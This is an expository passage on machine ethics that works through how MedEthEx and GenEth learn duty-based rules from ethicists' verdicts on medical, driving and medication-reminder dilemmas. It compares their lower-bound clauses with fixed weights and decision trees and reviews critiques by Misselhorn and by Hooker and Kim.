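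The disagreement might be smaller on the Andersons' cases, because Chandak and colleagues designed theirs to be hard. Their statistical method can also handle some contradictory data, whereas a search for a complete and consistent rule can't.

### Handing the scoring to a language model

Letting a language model do the scoring would at least remove the differences between users. In ValuePrism, a language model drafted the cases, and physicians revised the draft tags in 36% of the 50 cases that remained after review. The physicians who tagged the cases from scratch disagreed with the final tags 30% of the time, or on two or three of the eight tags in an average case. The reviewers may have accepted many tags because they were already in the draft.

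*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model, Gemma-4 31B, extracts moral dilemmas from a text and writes the competing duties as logical formulas. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, then tests the formulas. The model is prompted to make the two duties mutually exclusive where possible, since this is what makes a dilemma genuine. It is also prompted to represent the morally relevant facts as true-or-false variables, which leaves no obvious place for degrees of harm. Z3 can confirm that two formulas conflict, but not that they describe the right duties. The choices that MedEthEx makes in its scales are here in the wording of the prompt, which is easy to read and change, and in whatever the model learned in training.

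Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, also use a language model for the reference answers. They collected 450 moral dilemmas, mostly first-person accounts from online forums. Their features include some that MedEthEx lacks, such as the relationship between the people involved, the intention behind the action and how long its consequences last. DeepSeek V3 scored how closely each case fits consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the team treated these scores as the true values. They chose DeepSeek because, of several models, its scores were closest to those of human annotators, but the two sets of scores may still differ noticeably. DeepSeek also wrote some of the cases, where the team couldn't find enough real ones. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. If one model scores every case, its mistakes will also be consistent, and no disagreement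 between scorers will reveal them.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models notice the morally relevant features of a case. About 590 people compared answers from six models and from laypeople. On 12 vignettes from earlier research, four of the models identified these features better than the laypeople did, and none did worse. On 12 vignettes written for the study, with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail, three models did worse than the laypeople and none did better. Professional philosophers did about as well as the laypeople.

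Kilov and colleagues call the problem with the older vignettes pre-highlighting. The vignettes left out irrelevant details and described the rest in words like "steal" or "save", so much of the task was done before the models saw them. MedEthEx's stories also do this, with phrases like "untrue rumors" and surgery that is "simple and safe", which nearly give away the scores. A real medical record would contain much more and might not mention the rumour at all.

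Pre-highlighting may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets of vignettes differed in other ways and the judges came mostly from North America in one experiment and from Britain in the other. Newer models may also do better. But DeepSeek V3, which Aijaz and colleagues used to score their forum posts, was one of the three models that did worse than laypeople on the cluttered vignettes.

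## Learning a rule by hand: the MedEthEx example

MedEthEx learns only from the differentials, no matter who supplies the scores. Anderson and colleagues published the scores of all four training cases and the rule the program learned from them, so anyone can repeat the learning by hand.

The program has to learn a relation named *supersedes*. The statement supersedes(A, B) is true if action A is ethically preferable to action B. Swapping the two actions in each case provides the negative examples, which makes eight examples in all. The differentials are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy:

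| Case | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | accept over try again: (−4, −4, 3) | try again over accept: (4, 4, −3) |
| 2. Virus symptoms | accept over try again: (0, −2, 2) | try again over accept: (0, 2, −2) |
| 3. Chemotherapy | try again over accept: (2, 2, −2) | accept over try again: (−2, −2, 2) |
| 4. Facial surgery | try again over accept: (0, 4, −2) | accept over try again: (0, −4, 2) |

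### Raising the bounds

Each clause in MedEthEx consists of three lower bounds, one per duty. A clause covers a pair of actions if every differential is at least as high as its bound. The lowest possible differential is −4, so a clause with the bounds (−4, −4, −4) covers every pair. A rule with only this clause would be complete but not consistent, because it would make every action preferable to every other.

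The program raises the bounds until the clause no longer covers any negative example. If this also excludes some positive examples, the program adds another clause, starting at (−4, −4, −4), and raises its bounds in the same way. It stops when the clauses together cover every positive example. Anderson and Anderson describe these steps in most detail for GenEth, but the same steps also produce MedEthEx's published clauses.

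The first clause has to cover case 1, which has the differentials (−4, −4, 3). Raising the bound for nonmaleficence or beneficence would exclude case 1, so only the autonomy bound can be raised. Raising it to −2 excludes the first negative example, and raising it to −1 excludes the second. The other two negative examples have an autonomy differential of 2, so the bound has to go up to 3. The resulting clause, (−4, −4, 3), covers no negative examples, but it no longer covers cases 2, 3 and 4.

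The second clause has to cover case 2, with (0, −2, 2). Each of the remaining bounds has a separate job here:

- The negative example (0, 2, −2) equals case 2 on nonmaleficence and beats it on beneficence, so only autonomy can exclude it. The autonomy bound rises to −1, which excludes (4, 4, −3) as well.
- The negative example (−2, −2, 2) differs from case 2 only on nonmaleficence, so that bound rises to −1.
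- The negative example (0, −4, 2) differs from case 2 only on beneficence, so that bound rises to −3.

For case 3, with (2, 2, −2), an autonomy bound of −2 excludes (4, 4, −3), and a nonmaleficence bound of 1 excludes the other three negative examples. For case 4, with (0, 4, −2), the autonomy bound is again −2, and a beneficence bound of 3 excludes the other negative examples.

Some of these bounds look odd. Clause 3, for example, requires a nonmaleficence differential of at least 1, but no case in this dilemma can have a differential of exactly 1. The two actions' harm scores are always equal in size and opposite in sign, so the differential is even. The bound is 1 because the program raises a bound only as far as it has to, and any bound above 0 rules out the example it needed to exclude.

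Higher bounds would fit the eight examples too. For instance, clause 4 could also require a nonmaleficence differential of at least 0. Anderson and colleagues say that their program limits as few duties as possible, and that its clauses can extend well below the training case that produced them. Clause 2, for example, accepts an autonomy differential of −1, although its training case had 2. They regard this extension as somewhat speculative. The program treats the extra space as positive until a negative case turns up in it.

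### Four clauses for eighteen cases

This is the complete rule. One action is preferable to another if their differentials satisfy at least one row:

| Clause | Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least | Training case covered | Possible cases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 1 |

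Each training case satisfies exactly one clause. Case 1 fails the other three on nonmaleficence or beneficence. Case 2 fails clause 1 because its autonomy differential is 2 rather than 3. It also has too little nonmaleficence for clause 3 and too little beneficence for clause 4. Case 3 misses clause 4 by one point on beneficence, and case 4 misses clause 3 by one point on nonmaleficence. Their autonomy differentials are both too low for clauses 1 and 2. All four negative examples fail every clause.

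The last column counts the 18 possible cases of the dilemma. Clause 1 covers all nine in which the patient's decision is fully autonomous, whatever the harm or lost benefit. The other three clauses divide up the nine cases in which it is not:

| Harm at stake | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | accept (clause 2) | accept (clause 2) | try again (clause 4) |
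| Some | try again (clause 3) | try again (clause 3) | try again (clause 3) |
| Severe | try again (clause 3) | try again (clause 3) | try again (clause 3) |

The clauses overlap a little. Clause 2 also covers two of the fully autonomous cases, and clause 4 covers two cases that clause 3 already covers. Only clause 4 covers its own training case, the surgery patient, so the program could give no advice about that patient without it.

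To advise on a new case, MedEthEx tests *supersedes* in both directions. Suppose a patient refuses an injection out of panic, and going without it would do him some harm but wouldn't otherwise affect his quality of life. The differentials for accepting his refusal over trying again are (−2, 0, 2), which satisfy none of the four clauses. For trying again over accepting, they are (2, 0, −2), which satisfy clause 3. The program therefore returns "try again".

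Clauses 3 and 4 produce all the "try again" verdicts. Their autonomy bound of −2 excludes fully autonomous decisions, for which trying again has an autonomy differential of −3. In English, the worker should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean any harm (clause 3) or a large loss of benefit (clause 4). Clauses 1 and 2 cover the cases where the worker should accept the decision.

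Anderson and colleagues see support in this rule for Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good. Under the rule, one grade of harm is enough to justify another try, but lost benefit needs two. (No training case contained moderate harm on its own, so the first half of this comparison is an extrapolation.)

But harm and benefit never conflict in this dilemma, because both always favour trying again and only autonomy can favour accepting. Ross's claim is about what to do when one action avoids harm and the other brings a benefit, and the rule can't settle that question. Suppose the first action is as good as possible on nonmaleficence and as bad as possible on beneficence, the second is the reverse, and the two respect autonomy equally. The first has the differentials (4, −4, 0), which satisfy clause 3, and the second has (−4, 4, 0), which satisfy clause 4, so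 under the rule each action is preferable to the other.

Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether the rule works in other dilemmas with the same three duties. This example suggests the rule would need more training first, at least where harm and benefit conflict.

### What one more verdict can do

A single new case can change the rule more than one might expect. If ethicists decided that the doctor should accept the panicking patient's refusal after all, the new positive example would be (−2, 0, 2) and the negative example (2, 0, −2). Clause 3 covers the negative example, so the program would have to raise one of the clause's bounds. It couldn't raise the nonmaleficence or autonomy bound, because case 3 has the same scores as the negative example on both duties, so it would raise the beneficence bound to 1.

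The new positive example also needs a clause. The least restrictive one is (−4, −1, −1), which has no effective limit on harm. Suppose a patient refuses treatment out of panic, and refusing will probably cause severe harm, though the treatment wouldn't improve his quality of life. Accepting the refusal has the differentials (−4, 0, 2), which satisfy the new clause, and trying again no longer satisfies any clause. The program previously accepted a panicked refusal if the harm was moderate, and now it also accepts one if the harm is severe.

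No ethicist would have intended this, and one more training case with severe harm would correct it. The error arises because the program makes each clause as general as the negative examples allow, and none of the five cases combined severe harm with a decision that wasn't fully autonomous.

### Why not fixed weights?

In a simpler method, the program would multiply each differential by a fixed weight for its duty and prefer the first action if the total is above zero. Anderson and colleagues rejected this method as too crude, and Anderson and Anderson later added that the team had formally proved that weights are insufficient.

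A short calculation from the published training scores shows the problem. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy.

- Case 1 requires −4*n* − 4*b* + 3*a* to be above zero, so 4(*n* + *b*) must be less than 3*a*.
- Case 3 requires 2*n* + 2*b* − 2*a* to be above zero, so *n* + *b* must be more than *a*.

Case 2 requires *b* to be less than *a*, and case 4 requires *b* to be more than half of *a*, so *a* must be positive. If *n* + *b* is more than *a*, then 4(*n* + *b*) is more than 4*a*, which is more than 3*a* because *a* is positive. No set of weights therefore fits all four cases, although four simple clauses do.

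But the calculation depends on the scale for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 or +1 and trying again scores −1, so the differential is 3 for a fully autonomous decision and 2 for a partially autonomous one. With fixed weights, full autonomy can therefore count only one and a half times as much as partial autonomy. To match the verdicts, it would have to count more than twice as much, because partial autonomy loses to moderate harm combined with a moderate loss of benefit, while full autonomy wins even when both are twice as large.

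These scores are only labels for two kinds of decision, and nothing in the verdicts makes +2 the right number for full autonomy. Suppose it scores +7 instead, and everything else stays the same. The differential is now 8 for a fully autonomous decision and still 2 for the rest. With weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy, the sums come out as follows:

- If the decision is fully autonomous, autonomy contributes 8 in favour of accepting. The other two duties contribute at most 4 × 1.1 + 4 × 0.6 = 6.8 in favour of trying again, so accepting always wins.
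- If it is not fully autonomous, autonomy contributes 2. Some harm contributes 2.2 and a large benefit 2.4, and either is enough for another try. Some benefit alone contributes only 1.2, which is not.

This is also a calculation from the published scores, and it reproduces all 18 verdicts. Suitable weights exist if and only if the score for full autonomy is above +5. So the impossibility result is correct for the scale that Anderson and colleagues chose, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are too complex to reproduce with weights.

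The clauses are still preferable in one respect, because the weights work only if harm and benefit have a maximum. If ethicists added a third grade of harm, worse than "severe", harm and benefit could contribute 6 × 1.1 + 4 × 0.6 = 9 in favor of trying again, enough to outweigh a fully autonomous refusal. Clause 1 puts no limit on harm, so a version adapted to the wider scale would still require the worker to accept the refusal.

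The two rules give the same verdict on every case in the dilemma but treat autonomy differently. The weighted rule makes autonomy a very heavy consideration that enough harm can outweigh, while the clause lets no amount of harm outweigh it. An ethicist can read this directly from the clause, but to see how the weighted rule treats autonomy, she would have to compare the weights with the highest and lowest values on the scales.

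### Decision trees and rules extracted from opaque models

A learning program can also produce a decision tree, which is readable, as clauses are. The tree applies a series of questions to each example, such as "Is the autonomy differential at least 3?", and each branch ends in a verdict. To build one, a program searches for the question that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones, then repeats this within each branch.

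Anderson and Anderson concede that building a decision tree seems more rigorous than inductive logic programming (ILP). But they report that trees built from GenEth's six driving cases gave a rule that covered fewer cases outside the training set and was harder to understand than ILP's rule, whichever method they used to choose the tree's questions.

The best first question for MedEthEx's eight examples can isolate only one of them. Asking whether the autonomy differential is at least 3 isolates case 1. Asking whether the nonmaleficence differential is −3 or lower does too, because case 1 is the only example with −4 there. Both questions divide the examples in the same way, so any method that chooses questions by how well they separate the examples must rate them equally.

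The first question can lead to a tree that gets all 18 cases right. The second leads to a tree that selects an action *because* it does much worse on nonmaleficence. If a patient refuses life-saving treatment out of panic, that tree would select accepting the refusal. A designer could forbid such questions, but this would add the assumption that doing better on a duty never counts against an action. The Andersons' clauses already include that assumption because they have only lower bounds.

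Even the good tree is harder to read. In one version, the branch for the virus patient has seven questions. Written as a rule, that branch sets both upper and lower bounds on all three differentials, whereas clause 2 has only three lower bounds.

ILP can express much more than MedEthEx's clauses use. The grandparent rule needed a third person who links the other two, and conditions like this are a main reason to use ILP instead of simpler rule learners. MedEthEx's clauses only compare three numbers with three bounds. Anderson and colleagues also valued being able to easily add and update background knowledge in ILP. But Anderson and Anderson later concluded that ethical principles don't seem to need so rich a language, because lists of bounds can express them fully. The choice of ILP matters less than the choice of lower bounds as the form of the rule, since a simpler program that searched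 for such bounds could learn the same four clauses.

A different approach is to train an opaque classifier, such as a support vector machine, and extract rules from it afterwards. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with a boundary that can be curved. Diederich, in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, traces rule extraction from these machines back to earlier attempts to get comprehensible rules out of neural networks. Both kinds of extraction aim to explain how the system made a decision or why it reached a certain result.

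Anderson and Anderson object that the extracted rules may be neither exclusive nor exhaustive, so some cases could fall under several rules and others under none. MedEthEx's clauses aren't exclusive either, since clauses 3 and 4 overlap. This causes no problem within the 18 cases, because overlapping clauses never support opposite actions there. Gaps would be more serious, since an adviser can't give advice on a case that no rule covers.

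Extraction also leaves two things to check, the classifier and the rule meant to describe it. If they give different answers for a patient, the classifier makes the decision and the rule gives the wrong explanation. In MedEthEx, the clauses themselves make the decision. Anderson and Anderson add that a user can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it. For example, the advice about the panicking patient comes from clause 3, which exists because of the chemotherapy case. A doctor who sees no real similarity between the two patients has a specific reason to doubt the advice.

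They also object that some extraction methods need to set aside part of the training data, and four cases are too few for that. Without the surgery case, the same learning procedure gives only three clauses, and the beneficence bound of clause 2 stays at −4. The program would then advise the doctor to accept the depressed patient's refusal of surgery.

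## Letting the list of features grow: the GenEth example

The developers of MedEthEx fixed its three duties and their grades before they trained it. GenEth starts with no features, duties or scales, and an ethicist supplies them case by case in a dialogue with the program. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) had already proposed learning features and duties in this way. Anderson and Anderson presented GenEth in 2014 and published a longer journal version in 2018.

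The program's only fixed commitment is a format for describing dilemmas, which starts from features and the duties based on them:

- **Feature**: a property of an action that matters morally, such as harm. An integer records how strongly it is present (positive) or absent (negative).
- **Duty**: an obligation to maximise or minimise one feature. A duty to maximise has the same score as its feature, and a duty to minimise has the opposite sign, so an action with −1 for harm gets +1 for minimising harm.

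Like MedEthEx, GenEth represents actions as lists of scores, cases as lists of duty differentials, and principles as clauses made of lower bounds. But in GenEth the lists can get longer and the scales wider during training. GenEth also infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the preferred action or absent from the other one, and a duty to minimise it in the opposite situation. The ethicist then confirms or rejects this guess.

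Anderson and Anderson keep time and probability out of this format. They call them meta-features because, in their view, these affect a feature's score but are not ethically relevant in themselves. A one-in-ten chance of killing a pedestrian therefore has to become a single harm score, and someone has to decide how that score compares with the score for a certain but minor injury.

### Six driving cases

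The worked example in the 2014 paper is the car that can take control or leave the driver in charge. The ethicist ends up with five features, each with a duty to maximise it: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. The scores below are in that order.

| Case | Take control | Leave driver in charge | Verdict | Differentials |
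|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | 1, −1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0, 0 | leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of lane for no visible reason | 1, 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0, 0 | take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | 0, 0, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, −1, 1 | leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4. Driver brakes for a bale of hay with a car close behind | −1, 0, −1, 0, 2 | −2, 0, 1, 0, −2 | take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
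| 5. Driver speeds heavily without any excuse | 0, 0, −1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1, −2, 0 | take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and hasn't braked | 0, 0, −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

The ethicist enters the cases one at a time. After each one, GenEth starts again from a clause that covers everything and raises its bounds using all the cases so far.

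After case 1, the program has only the first three features, and the rule has a single condition, an autonomy differential of at least −1. Taking control always has an autonomy differential of −2, so under this rule the car never takes control.

Case 2 changes the rule to "lane at least 1, or both lane and autonomy at least −1". The car now takes over if that improves lane keeping, and otherwise leaves the driver in charge. Case 3 adds the features for speed and harm, but the rule stays the same because it already gives the right verdict.

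Case 4 doesn't add a feature, but it needs wider scales for collision and harm, from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. The rule after four cases has three clauses:

- lane at least 1
- collision at least 1
- lane at least −1, autonomy at least −1 and harm prevention at least −3

This rule would be dangerous on the road. Taking control in case 4 is better by one point on collision and by four points on harm, so either duty could explain the verdict, but the program used collision. It also raised the harm bound in the last clause only as far as it had to, to −3. In case 6, the driver is about to hit a person. Leaving him in control has a harm differential of −2, which satisfies the last clause, and taking control satisfies none of the three, so the rule would let the car hit the pedestrian.

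The remaining two cases correct this, and the final rule has five clauses:

| Clause | Conditions | Training cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| 2 | collision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| 3 | harm prevention ≥ 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | speed limit ≥ 1 and harm prevention ≥ −1 | 5 |
| 5 | lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm prevention all ≥ −1 | 1 |

The last column comes from checking the differentials against the printed clauses. The text of the 2014 paper has cases 1 and 5 swapped, with clause 4 covering case 1 and clause 5 covering case 5. That can't be right, because case 1 has a speed differential of 0 and clause 4 requires at least 1. Case 5 has an autonomy differential of −2, and clause 5 requires at least −1. Perhaps the program listed its clauses in a different order from the paper. The error doesn't affect any verdict, but the text gives the wrong clause as the reason the car stopped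 a speeding driver.

One bound is also higher than the six cases require. Clause 5 needs a speed bound to exclude the reverse of case 5, which has a speed differential of −4, so −3 would be enough. The published bound is −1, and Anderson and Anderson don't explain why. Clause 4 supports taking control from a driver who is only slightly over the limit, but with a bound of −3, clause 5 would have supported leaving him in charge.

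The final rule still has a gap. Suppose the driver is about to scrape an empty parked car and nobody is in danger. Taking control would prevent the collision, and its differentials are (2, 0, −2, 0, 0), which satisfy clause 2. Leaving the driver in charge has the differentials (−2, 0, 2, 0, 0), which satisfy clause 5 because that clause has no bound on collision. Under the final rule, each action is therefore preferable to the other. This is an ordinary case, since the dilemma's definition includes being about to hit an object.

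One more training case would close the gap, and GenEth's help function might lead the ethicist to it. On request, it suggests what kind of case to enter next, such as one with a combination of duties that the rule doesn't yet include. The ethicist still has to come up with the specific example, here the parked car, herself.

### From a decision back to its cases

GenEth's interface shows a graph that connects each case to its features, duties and clause, to help a user trace a clause back to its cases. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Anderson and Anderson also describe displaying every case that a given clause covers.

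Suppose the car takes control because the driver hasn't noticed a cyclist. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), an outside account of GenEth, describes a two-step explanation. The system states how the two options compare on each feature (taking control is better at preventing harm and worse for autonomy), then cites the principle, here clause 3. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, add the source cases to the explanation, which are meant to justify the action by analogy.

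For the cyclist, the source cases are the hospital trip, the bale of hay and the person in front of the car. The person in front of the car is a very good analogy. The hospital trip is a strange one, because the right action there was to leave the driver in charge. Clause 3 covers both because it refers only to harm, not to who is driving, so a reader who finds the comparison far-fetched has learned something useful about the clause.

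The reason for a verdict can also change while the ethicist's view of the case stays the same. After four cases, the hospital verdict depended on the clause that leaves the driver in charge by default. Two later cases about other drivers changed the rule, and the verdict now depends on clause 3, which is about preventing harm. So a clause traced in this way is the program's simplest grouping of the cases, and may not be the reason the ethicist had in mind.

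The Andersons returned to the subject with Liao in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018). The paper uses formal argumentation, a logic for representing arguments and the conflicts between them, to make explicit the knowledge that is only implicit in a learned agent of this kind. They evidently thought the clauses left something unexplained.

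### What happens when two cases contradict each other

The driving example has no contradiction. The workshop paper gives a better demonstration, in which the ethicist builds a rule for whether a system should notify an overseer when a patient refuses medication after a reminder.

In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the drug, and the right action is to notify. The ethicist names harm as the relevant feature, and GenEth infers a duty to minimise it.

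In the second case, the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify. The ethicist names benefit as the relevant feature. Because benefit is absent from the preferred action, GenEth infers a duty to *minimise* benefit, which she rejects. But if the duty is to maximise benefit, the preferred action is worse on the only duty considered, which contradicts GenEth's requirement that a preferable action do better than the alternative on at least one duty. A wider scale for benefit wouldn't help, so the program prompts her for another feature. She names respect for autonomy, then goes back and scores it in the first case too.

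In the third case, the drug would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the right action is to notify. On the existing scales, this case has the same scores as the second one and the opposite verdict. GenEth detects the contradiction and gives the ethicist three ways out:

- withdraw one of the verdicts
- name a feature that distinguishes the cases
- widen the scale of a feature they share

She widens the scale for benefit, so that the large benefit scores 2 and the small one still scores 1.

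The resulting rule has three clauses, with the same bounds as the last three clauses of the MedEthEx rule. Anderson and Anderson count this as a first validation, because GenEth arrived at the earlier rule without starting from that rule's duties or scales. They write that the two rules give equivalent responses for this dilemma.

That holds only for refusals that aren't fully autonomous. MedEthEx's first clause, which accepts every fully autonomous refusal, has no counterpart here because autonomy has only one grade. If a patient refuses a life-saving drug out of long-standing religious conviction, MedEthEx accepts his decision, but under the new rule the system notifies the overseer. According to a footnote, a dilemma for autonomous systems doesn't need so wide a scale for autonomy. This may be correct, since calling a nurse is a smaller intrusion than pressing a patient to change his mind.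 But the dialogue didn't establish it, because the ethicist never entered a case like the religious patient's, which could have produced a contradiction and revealed that a grade was missing.

The fourth case goes beyond MedEthEx. The drug again offers only a small benefit, but the patient doesn't respond to the reminder at all, and the right action is to notify. This contradicts the second case, where the patient said that he didn't want the drug. The ethicist decides that the difference is a lack of interaction, and GenEth infers a duty to maximise interaction. The final rule is to notify if at least one of these conditions holds:

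- harm prevention is at least 1
- interaction is at least 1
- benefit is at least 3

A fourth clause covers the cases where the system should not notify. Its lower bounds are −1 for harm prevention, autonomy and interaction, and −3 for benefit.

### What the ethicist still decides

The program can prove that two cases need to differ somewhere. It can't determine where, and the ethicist's answer affects later cases. She had at least two other ways to deal with the silent patient:

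- She could have decided that silence isn't a refusal, so that neither action respects or violates his autonomy. Autonomy would then score 0 in the fourth case, and the contradiction would disappear without a new feature.
- She could have counted silence as a sign of possible harm, since he may have fainted. The harm clause would then already give the right verdict.

These answers lead to different advice. Suppose a silent patient misses a dose that makes no difference to him. With the interaction feature, the system notifies the overseer. If silence only removes the autonomy score, the two actions score the same and the rule ranks neither above the other. GenEth accepts any of these answers, because each one removes the contradiction.

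In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object that the Andersons' method relies on ethicists' intuitions, and quote the Andersons' statement that intuitions supplied both the degrees to which actions satisfy duties and the preferable actions. GenEth relies on the ethicist's judgment even more, because she also supplies the features. If her verdicts conflict because of the order in which she read the cases, the program will detect the conflict, but she can always remove it by adding a feature instead of withdrawing a verdict.

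Hooker and Kim also argue that the method can't treat autonomy properly. In their example, a company gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which pleases the media and raises its share price. If ten thousand people benefit, they say, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the total benefit, but if only one shareholder benefits, −2 would be enough.

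This assumes that the system adds up the scores, which GenEth doesn't do. A clause can require a minimum for autonomy however large the benefit is. But the example does show how much depends on the ethicist. If the cases are scored only on benefit and autonomy, and the benefit is large, sending the manager to prison gets the same scores as notifying the overseer about the drug that stops debilitating symptoms. An ethicist who enters the obvious verdict gets a contradiction. She might resolve it by adding a more severe grade of autonomy violation, or a new feature for injustice or dishonesty. Only the new feature would help with a later case in which the company lies about someone without interfering with that person's choices.

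The method also does nothing to discourage the ethicist from adding features. The reminder rule has four features and four clauses for four cases, and the driving rule has five features and five clauses for six cases. If every awkward verdict gets its own feature, the rule will fit the training cases perfectly but come close to being a list of them. One could test a new feature by giving it to a second ethicist, along with fresh cases, and seeing whether it helps predict her verdicts. The "lack of interaction" feature would probably pass, since a patient's silence is a cause for concern for reasons that have little to do with his medication.

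## How much moral theory is built in before learning starts

MedEthEx started with three duties from a textbook, and GenEth starts with none. Both then learn from verdicts on particular cases. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2019) treats the Andersons' work on elder care as top-down, although learning from cases seems bottom-up, and considers it the most promising top-down attempt in that area. If she is right, the verdicts only set the weights in a theory that the designers had already chosen.

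Misselhorn defines a hybrid approach as one that starts from a fixed framework of values and adapts it to particular contexts by learning. MedEthEx seems to fit this definition, since its duties are fixed and the program learns how to balance them. However, she calls the Andersons' approach top-down because they base it on moral principles adopted in advance from Beauchamp and Childress.

She grants that the system learns general rules from sample cases, but objects that these rules stay rigid afterwards, treating a patient who is terrified of falling the same as one who hates being fussed over. In the system she proposes, a care robot would ask each user about scenarios, such as how soon it should intervene if they haven't moved for a while. It would then build a profile of how the user ranks autonomy, health and privacy, and keep adjusting it.

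Whether the program is top-down or bottom-up depends on which part one looks at. The duties come from a textbook, and the program learns from cases how to balance them. When a patient refuses a pill, it applies the rule it has already learned.

Misselhorn also objects that the Andersons rely on ethicists rather than on the people receiving care, and that this prevents the system from adapting to individuals. But the learning program can use anyone's verdicts, so someone could train it on one patient's answers and get a rule that reflects that patient's judgments. Asking ethicists is a separate choice, which Michael Anderson defends in the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). He thinks ethics is a field of expertise like any other, and that everyday moral intuition is partial and inconsistent.

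Her remaining complaint is about the three duties, which really are built in. They don't distinguish physical health from mental well-being, and they leave out dignity, bodily integrity and the privacy of the data that a care robot collects. Training MedEthEx on more verdicts could not make it account for privacy, because none of its duties covers it.

### What comes before the first verdict

The list of duties is the easiest assumption to notice. Others are in the format of the cases, and GenEth shares them.

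Anderson and colleagues chose an action-based theory, which tells an agent what to do in a dilemma, because it gives a machine definite principles to follow. GenEth represents an action only by the degree to which each morally relevant feature is present or absent. A doctor who tries again to persuade a patient because he is concerned for her therefore gets the same scores as one who tries again because he hates losing an argument, unless the ethicist adds motive as a feature. A virtue ethicist, who starts from character, would say the scores leave out the main difference between the two doctors. This omission probably matters little for a program that only advises on what to do next.

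The format also keeps only the difference between the two actions' scores on each duty. An action that scores −1 on a duty where the alternative scores −2 has a differential of 1, and so does an action that scores +2 where the alternative scores +1. Both options violate the duty in the first pair, and neither does in the second. No clause can distinguish these pairs, or express an absolute ban such as "never violate this duty, whatever the alternative". This does no harm in MedEthEx's dilemma, where the two actions' scores mirror each other and can be recovered from the differentials. It could matter in GenEth's driving dilemma, where the driver with the bale of hay ahead faces a collision of some kind whichever action the car chooses.

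Finally, doing better on a duty can never count against an action, because a clause sets only minimum differentials. Under this dominance assumption, if an action is right, any action whose duty differentials are all at least as high is right too. Anderson and colleagues call the assumption a "commonsense inference".

What remains to learn is where the minimums lie, or in moral terms, how much of one duty it takes to override another.

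### Counting MedEthEx's eighteen cases

MedEthEx's dilemma is small enough to work out how much of the rule comes from each source. Four verdicts settle four of the 18 possible cases directly. The dominance assumption then extends them:

- **Antibiotic (accept).** The patient's decision is fully autonomous, and the harm and lost benefit are as large as the scales allow. If accepting is right here, it is right in the other eight cases with a fully autonomous decision, where no more is at stake.
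- **Virus symptoms (accept).** A small benefit doesn't justify another try, so no benefit at all doesn't either. This settles one more case.
- **Chemotherapy (try again).** Some harm and some lost benefit together justify another try. So do the three combinations in which one or both are larger.
- **Facial surgery (try again).** A large benefit is enough without any harm. Adding harm gives only cases that the chemotherapy verdict has already settled.

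The total is 4 + 12 = 16. Dominance alone accounts for two thirds of the rule's answers. No training case could have counted against it, because if ethicists had given verdicts that violated it, the program would have found no complete and consistent rule.

The assumption is hard to fault in this dilemma. Someone who thinks a doctor must accept a patient's considered refusal even when it will be fatal is unlikely to think the doctor should keep arguing when less is at stake.

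In the two remaining cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous, the treatment would prevent some or severe harm, and no benefit is at stake. Trying again has the differentials (2, 0, −2) for some harm and (4, 0, −2) for severe harm. Both are lower on beneficence than the chemotherapy case, which has (2, 2, −2), so dominance doesn't support trying again. It doesn't support accepting the refusal either, because accepting does worse on nonmaleficence in these cases than in the virus case.

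MedEthEx returns "try again" in both open cases because the program favors general clauses, which limit as few duties as possible. No training case required a limit on beneficence in the clause for the chemotherapy patient, so the program set none, and the clause covers both open cases. A more cautious program that relied only on dominance would have given no advice in either.

### The claim that harm outweighs benefit

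The support that Anderson and colleagues see in the rule for Ross's ranking of harm above benefit depends entirely on those two cases. Dominance allows three ways of filling them in:

| Some harm, no lost benefit | Severe harm, no lost benefit | What the finished rule implies |
|---|---|---|
| try again | try again | harm counts for more than benefit |
| accept | try again | harm and benefit count equally |
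| accept | accept | benefit counts for more than harm |

For refusals that aren't fully autonomous, the middle row amounts to a simple points rule. Some harm counts as one point and severe harm as two, benefit is scored the same way, and the rule is to try again if the total is at least two. The virus patient scores one and the chemotherapy and surgery patients each score two, so the rule matches every training verdict. It gives a grade of harm the same weight as a grade of benefit, which is closer to Bentham than to Ross. Writing it as clauses for all 18 cases takes six instead of four.

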